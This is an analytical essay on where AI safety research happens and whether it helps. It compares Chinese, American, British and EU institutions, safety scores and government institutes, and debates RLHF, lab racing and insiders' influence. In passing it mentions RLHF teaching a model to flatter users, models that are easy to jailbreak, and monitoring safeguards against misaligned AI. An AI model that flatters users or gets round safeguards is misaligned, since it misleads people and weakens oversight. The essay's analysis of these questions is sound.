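The field survey's technical list has one Chinese entry, the group at Peking University. Yet Tsinghua University published 588 safety articles in the observatory's data, more than any other organisation except Carnegie Mellon, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published 494. The survey lists organisations that focus on AI safety, whereas much of the Chinese work takes place in general universities and state laboratories. The observatory's data include these institutions but leave out anything written in Chinese.

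A subtler problem is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared policy texts and found that *anquan* tends to appear with terms such as stability, testing and filing with regulators, while "safety" in EU texts is most closely associated with health. Someone who searches for "safety" could therefore miss a Chinese paper on alignment, or count one on content control.

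The broad figures may also exaggerate how much Chinese research concerns severe harm. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models, with 11 groups writing a large part of them. The observatory's total averages 94 a month. The periods and methods differ, but probably only a minority of the observatory's articles were about severe harm.

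### Differences within and between countries

Counting Google DeepMind as American, the five American companies score between 0.65 and 2.66, and the three Chinese companies score between 0.47 and 0.88. Mistral, the only French company, scores 0.33. If nationality made no difference, the three Chinese companies would rank this low or lower against the American ones about one time in 14.

Differences between countries account for just over half of the variation in the nine scores, measured by squared distance from the average. But even sorting the companies at random into groups of five, three and one would put a quarter of it between groups on average. Nearly all the variation within countries is among the American companies.

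Google DeepMind could reasonably count as British, since it was founded in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, though its owner is in California. Counting it as British lowers the American average only from 1.78 to 1.73, so the gap with China remains.

We can't learn much from comparing countries, because the result depends on whether Google DeepMind is counted as American or British. If it is counted as American, the United States, China and France rank in the same order for number of safety articles and for average score, a correlation of 1. If it is counted as British, Britain has the best average score but only the third-most safety articles, and the correlation drops to 0.4.

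### What xAI shows about living in the same city

The four Bay Area companies can hire from the same pool of researchers and are subject to the same state laws, but their scores cover most of the Index's range. Only DeepSeek and Mistral scored below xAI.

A company with safety researchers nearby can still choose not to hire them, and xAI hired hardly any for most of 2025. It might have scored even lower without them nearby, though. xAI published a safety framework, which no Chinese company in the Index has done, and its adviser Dan Hendrycks ran a safety organisation in San Francisco.

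China offers a similar comparison. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University and is based in Beijing, close to the country's best-known safety researchers. It scored 0.88, and Alibaba, about 1,100 kilometres away in Hangzhou, scored 0.87.

### Government safety institutes

A government may also find it easier to hire safety researchers in a city that has many of them. The field survey estimated that the UK AI Security Institute had 50 technical staff, more than it found at Anthropic, and another 25 in governance.

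*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The institute has attracted technical experts despite paying less than companies do, and evaluators in several countries use its testing software, Inspect.

Some of these findings have changed products. In September 2025, OpenAI said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protection against biological misuse. CAISI, its American counterpart, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. These fixes are useful, but neither institute is publicly known to have stopped a launch.

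The British institute has no legal power to make companies submit models, so it depends on their goodwill and the US government's. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to make sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

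The administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, which is long enough for a tester to miss a model's entire test period, since some outside testers have had less than a week with a model.

The American government has a smaller specialist staff but has had more effect on releases. The field survey lists only 10 people at CAISI and classifies them under governance. But the Commerce Department could suspend Claude Fable 5 with export controls, and the administration asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials had begun choosing which organisations could use the newest models, which developers used to decide themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves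 releases.

That power came from law and politics more than from expertise. Officials apparently suspended Fable because of a warning from Amazon, not their own tests. Britain, by contrast, has many experts but little authority. Four months before the access dispute, Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Britain may have the better staff for the job, but the September request showed that it doesn't control access.

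The institute does have British politicians' attention. In November 2026 it told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

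### China's record

Chinese safety research is growing quickly. The yearly number of Chinese safety articles rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American ones, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's data. About 14% of each country's articles were among the most cited, so China's growth includes influential work. Safety still made up only 1% of Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2021, compared with 5% of American ones, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

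In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. But none of these three has published a safety framework. The reviewers who graded them for the Future of Life Institute thought the grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and called leaving long-term safety to the government "complete passivity".

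That regulation is binding, but much of it deals with other harms. One new rule bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes political requirements in the standards for generative AI, so a model can pass a Chinese "safety" test partly by avoiding forbidden opinions. According to an interview discussed in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government.

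State bodies do test models. The same newsletter covers a state-backed evaluation that rated two of 15 Chinese models high risk but kept most of the results anonymous. A state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank also ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

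Safety researchers in China have some influence on the state. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a new standards group on AI safety and called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Such influence matters more in a system where companies wait for official rules. China also launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little was publicly known about it.

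Recent headlines in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and limits on the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

A new safety department doesn't necessarily employ many safety researchers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reportedly created one for AI data and safety that ranks alongside its main AI research division. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team and its listed work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data, so it may have few safety researchers.

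### What Western scorecards may not see

A Chinese company may send test results to a regulator and publish nothing, and a scorecard built from public documents will then give it no credit. The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this by giving its reviewers an explanation of Chinese rules. The grades by domain suggest that a problem remains:

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
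|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 |

These averages come from the published letter grades and count every F as zero, so the exact scores may be slightly higher. The gap almost disappears in Current Harms, the domain that relies most on outside tests of the models. It is widest in Risk Assessment, where reviewers depend on companies to describe their own tests.

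Secrecy therefore plausibly explains part of China's low scores, but probably not all of them. Current Harms also covers lawsuits and military contracts, which lowered some American grades, and CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* points out that a shortage of advanced chips limits safety evaluation as well as training, so Chinese developers may actually run fewer tests.

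Having weaker models does little to justify a developer's lack of a safety framework. The British AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. When those closed models came out, OpenAI and Anthropic had already had frameworks for about two years.

### Strict laws and a last-placed company

The European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules, and Mistral, its leading developer, came last in the Index. The Future of Life Institute calls this "European dissonance". The survey's list of governance organisations includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces the rules, but its list of technical organisations includes nobody in Paris, where Mistral is based.

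The Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the European Commission could enforce the rules for these models, so its findings don't show that regulation failed. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, so it may have shown regulators a framework that the public hasn't seen.

EU law applies to any company that offers its models in Europe, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can't explain why they score higher than Mistral. Mistral's size and its leaders' opinions are better explanations. Reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Later editions of the Index will be a fairer test of the law, especially if Mistral improves more than companies that were already doing most of what the law requires.

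### Do researchers bring policy, or do companies bring both?

In the Bay Area, AI companies seem to have attracted many of the safety researchers. About three-quarters of the technical workers counted there belong to organisations founded in 2021 or later, more than five years after OpenAI. One of these is Anthropic, whose founders came directly from OpenAI. California then passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, and lawmakers had an obvious reason to write one because so many developers were in the state.

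In London, government policy helped create the concentration of safety researchers. The government set up its institute in November 2023, and by 2025 the institute employed about 50 of the city's 120 technical safety workers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a wider group of organisations, including Apollo Research, that developed around the institute and the 2023 summit. DeepMind had already been drawing AI researchers to London for over a decade, which probably made it easier for the institute to hire.

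Canada helps separate the two explanations because it has many safety researchers and no frontier developer. Its government has nothing comparable to Washington's control over a launch. Montreal's researchers have to influence developers from a distance, and two of them, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, are among the seven reviewers who grade companies for the Index. The EU has few specialised safety researchers but a strict law. Across these places, legal power over developers is much more closely associated with hosting them or being a market they want to sell in than with the number of researchers.

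Britain comes closest to a before-and-after test because its government hired dozens of safety researchers for its AI Safety Institute within about two years. Google DeepMind, which is based near the institute, published its first safety framework six months after the institute opened. Anthropic and OpenAI, more than 8,000 kilometres away, had already published theirs.

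## Can nearby safety research make development riskier?

Nearby safety research can make development riskier in at least two ways. Alignment researchers helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, and people worried about safety founded several of the companies now racing each other. Critics also say that safety teams make companies look better than they are, and that researchers criticise a company less once they work for it. The evidence for these effects is mixed, and nobody has shown whether the harm outweighs the good that safety researchers do.

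### When safety research improves the product

The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, published the version that AI developers later adopted. They wanted to solve an alignment problem. People often know what they want from an AI system but can't write it down as a precise goal, and a system that pursues a badly written goal can do something nobody wanted.

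The method has three steps:

1. People look at pairs of results, such as two answers to the same question, and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means about 73%.
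3. The main model practises producing answers that get high scores.

In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot learned to do backflips without anyone having to define a good backflip. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Five years later, the same method made language models much easier to use. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, only to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. In early 2022 the company used human feedback to train versions that followed instructions. People preferred the answers of a small version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, came out that November and had a million users within five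 days.

Christiano defended the work in January 2023, arguing that researchers need to get simple alignment methods working before they can make progress on harder problems. He thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and that it had added little to their profits up to then because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also warned that without such methods, people would underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden change.

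OpenAI's 2022 results partly support him. In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the largest model trained with feedback to plain GPT-3. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. Since 50% would mean no difference, adding the examples closed two-fifths of the gap. The remaining advantage was large, and a product that needs no special prompting appeals to far more people. ChatGPT's success also made Google hurry to release its own chatbot. Safety researchers therefore probably made the race start somewhat sooner, but other people would have started it without them.

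RLHF has made models safer too, by teaching them to refuse dangerous requests. But training on people's approval can teach a model to flatter users, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update in 2025.

Proximity helped turn the research into a product, because OpenAI's own alignment researchers worked on the instruction-following models. But proximity wasn't enough by itself, since DeepMind's researchers had also helped develop the method and OpenAI still released its chatbot first.

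### Safety-minded founders who join the race

Worry about safety has repeatedly led people to start new AI companies, each adding a competitor. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk presented xAI as another safer alternative.

Whether adding a careful company makes AI development safer depends on how much safer it is than the others and how much it speeds them up. Suppose three companies are racing to build an extremely powerful AI, and whichever wins has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A fourth company joins, with a risk of 15%. If it has a one-in-four chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 26.25%. But more competition may leave every company with less time for testing. If this adds more than 3.75 percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk will be higher than it was before the fourth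 company joined.

In this calculation, it always looks better for the careful company to get further ahead. If it wins half the time, the break-even point doubles to 7.5 points. The case for joining also depends on how risky the competitors are. If their risk is 20% instead of 30%, the break-even point with four equal companies is only 1.25 points.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) argues that this kind of reasoning has distorted Anthropic's judgement. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter. He believes his former colleagues are sincere, and sees that as part of the problem. In his view, people who think Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to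 justify.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He thinks this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because a better opinion of them would weaken its reason for racing. He also thinks Anthropic has sped up Chinese developers through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

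Jacob Coxon gave a similar reason for resigning. He said that rushing to solve alignment during a race requires extraordinary confidence that there is no better way (statement reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). He thought there might be a better way, because the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more realistic.

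Both men worked on making models more capable, so they took part in the race but may not have seen many of the safety decisions. The changes Zarkesh describes could also have a simpler cause, since Anthropic had more and more money at stake. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up fits his claim that the company is pushing the frontier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made its competitors go faster. OpenAI and Google would have been rivals even without Anthropic.

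### Does a careful leader raise everyone's standards?

Anthropic's main reply is its "race to the top" argument that rivals will copy a careful company if it is also one of the leaders. Lawmakers can also see from such a company's example that its safeguards are practical. A company with weak models would have less influence.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy. CA23 believes Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment research, and objects that this lead will probably be less than a month. The day after CA23 published this, Anthropic announced its delay of about six weeks.

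Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that he feels worse about the AI landscape without Anthropic than with it, but he is wary of arguments that rely on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

Developers copy each other's bad safety practices as well as the good ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessors a month after Anthropic announced embedded assessors from METR. All three companies also loosened their pause commitments. A developer with a reputation for caution, such as Anthropic, can lower standards elsewhere by abandoning a rule, because rivals could cite its decision to justify doing the same.

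Bad relations could also stop rivals from following a lab's example. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic can hardly set an example for companies it has antagonised, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). He was impressed that OpenAI had published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. These figures, which developers usually keep secret, could form the basis of an agreement on how fast to improve models. Zarkesh admits that OpenAI may prefer this measure out of self-interest.

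OpenAI's disclosure again tests the theory that one company's openness raises everyone's standards, this time with OpenAI going first. If the theory is right, Anthropic and Google should publish similar figures before any law requires it.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a higher standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), written under the pen name So8res. He is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the conditions that make it seem necessary. By that standard, raising a competitor's safety grade is not enough if the race continues.

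### Does a safety team change a company's conduct or only its image?

A reputation for safety helps with hiring. In 2024, Leike moved from OpenAI to almost the same job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, saw this as a sign that safety was becoming an advantage in competing for staff, and that Anthropic was benefiting most.

That advantage can also speed up capability research. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it recruit Zarkesh, who joined largely because he believed its founders understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He then worked on training models to use computers, which made the company's products more capable.

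Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, accuses Anthropic of using safety language to attract safety-minded people while lobbying against regulation. The company's record on regulation is more mixed. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, before Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53, a later California law, before the legislature passed it. In 2026 a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

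There is good evidence that warnings about AI are sincere and not, as some people suspect, a sales pitch. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that AI leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the industry are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This evidence tells us less about how AI companies behave, because a safety team can improve a company's image equally well whether or not it is sincere.

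Researchers need an independent measure of harm to separate image from conduct. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes that its members promised to follow. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government data on toxic releases to study the programme, and found that members were improving more slowly than companies outside it. The association had no serious penalties for members who ignored the codes.

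Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI developers, who have no public register of harmful releases. Outside tests of model behaviour are the closest substitute. If safety research improved only a company's image, companies that did more of it should have better policies and fuller reports but not better models. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI behave better than most, so improving the company's image can't be all that safety research does there. Google DeepMind's models have often done badly on these tests despite its many safety publications. A strong research record can therefore give customers too much confidence in a product, though these results don't mean that DeepMind's research is for show.

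### What employees feel free to say

Working for a developer does not stop people from warning about AI in general. Just before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote in a post that the company had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Nolan noted that key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

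Employees have less freedom to discuss particular models and decisions. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, though he can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Such rules are ordinary for employers, but this one limits what he can say about the subject he will know best. METR, not an employee, told the public how close Anthropic's private estimate of its own acceleration was to the threshold.

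Shares in the company create another pressure. Someone with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if a delay cuts the company's value by a tenth. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee said that this financial stake hardly affected their decisions. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee thought that friends, status and the wish not to hurt colleagues' feelings were stronger influences, and refusing shares would do nothing about those.

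Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that the same caution has spread to people who don't work for developers. According to Douglas, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest funder of AI safety and has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Young researchers hesitate to criticise frontier developers because they want mentors and jobs there. Much of this rests on Douglas's impressions and conversations with others in the field, but the incentives are easy to see.

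Frontier developers also hire experienced people from independent groups. Holden Karnofsky and Carlsmith both moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's share of the field's talent is a concern and that his own move added to it. Some people have since moved the other way, including Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR.

Donations from AI company employees may bring money back to independent groups. The Anthropic employee in the same discussion said the company adds three dollars for every dollar of shares that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their shares. A gift of $1 million could become $4 million, enough to pay several researchers for years. But those researchers would depend on donors whose wealth comes from a company the researchers may need to criticise.

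### Should worried researchers work inside?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) argued that safety work at these companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He was writing on 8 October 2026, a week after news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. He also rejected the claim that each company must win because no other would behave well, since he thinks none of them is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to build.

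Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. He had an interest in the outcome, because he was asking people to join groups like LawZero, his Montreal nonprofit. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Bengio says that for years he played down the risks of AI because he loved his research. He was a professor at the time, so leaving a company may not free a researcher from this kind of bias.

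The main arguments for staying are older than Bengio's letter. Benton reports that many safety researchers fear less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, though they also fear taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Carlsmith argues that slowing AI down mainly provides more time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make these systems safe. He adds that a developer is well placed to share evidence of danger and support regulation, so people inside can also help slow AI development.

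In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, imagines a rushed developer that is bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it, but employs ten people who are very worried about misaligned AI. The company would reverse anything they did that needed much computing power or got in their colleagues' way. Within those limits, they could still collect evidence of danger, install safeguards and do alignment research, which Shlegeris thinks could reduce the risk substantially. Researchers elsewhere could help by designing safeguards that fit the same limits.

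If ten people can do that much, the first few should matter more than the hundredth. The argument therefore favours joining a company like xAI over joining Anthropic, which is the opposite of what most safety researchers have done. xAI's tiny safety team has no known successes that support the argument, though a safeguard that took little effort and worked might never have become public.

Bengio and Shlegeris could both be right, because Bengio is mainly concerned with the race and Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* with risk at a single careless company. Suppose insiders reduce the risk from each new model by 20%, but their presence helps the industry build 1.3 times as many dangerous models before anyone solves alignment. Total risk then rises by about 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

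Neither of them sets out a test, but their arguments imply different results in several situations:

| Situation | If Bengio is right | If Shlegeris is right |
|---|---|---|
| Many safety staff leave one developer | Its safeguards barely change, and the people who left achieve more outside | Cheap safeguards such as monitoring get worse within months, and fewer warnings reach outsiders |
| About ten worried people join a careless developer | They mostly help it to ship products | Monitoring and evidence of danger improve, but release dates stay the same |
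| Staff find a serious problem that is costly to fix | The company releases the model anyway | A small team gets only the cheap part of the fix |
| Developers lose safety staff across the industry | The race slows, or governments act sooner | The race continues with less careful people |

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety researchers raised concerns, which is evidence that insiders can affect a costly decision. It is weak evidence about Shlegeris's ten people, because OpenAI has a large safety staff and was under heavy public pressure. The firings days later showed how quickly a company can remove people it no longer trusts, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a few insiders.

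SpaceX will provide a closer test if it sets up the safety team it has promised. Outsiders would need to know which safeguards its AI unit had before the team arrived, what the team asked for, and what the company refused. To judge the effect of a wave of departures, they would need similar records from before and after. Without those records, they couldn't tell whether an improvement after safety researchers left meant that the researchers hadn't mattered or that losing them had embarrassed the company into acting.
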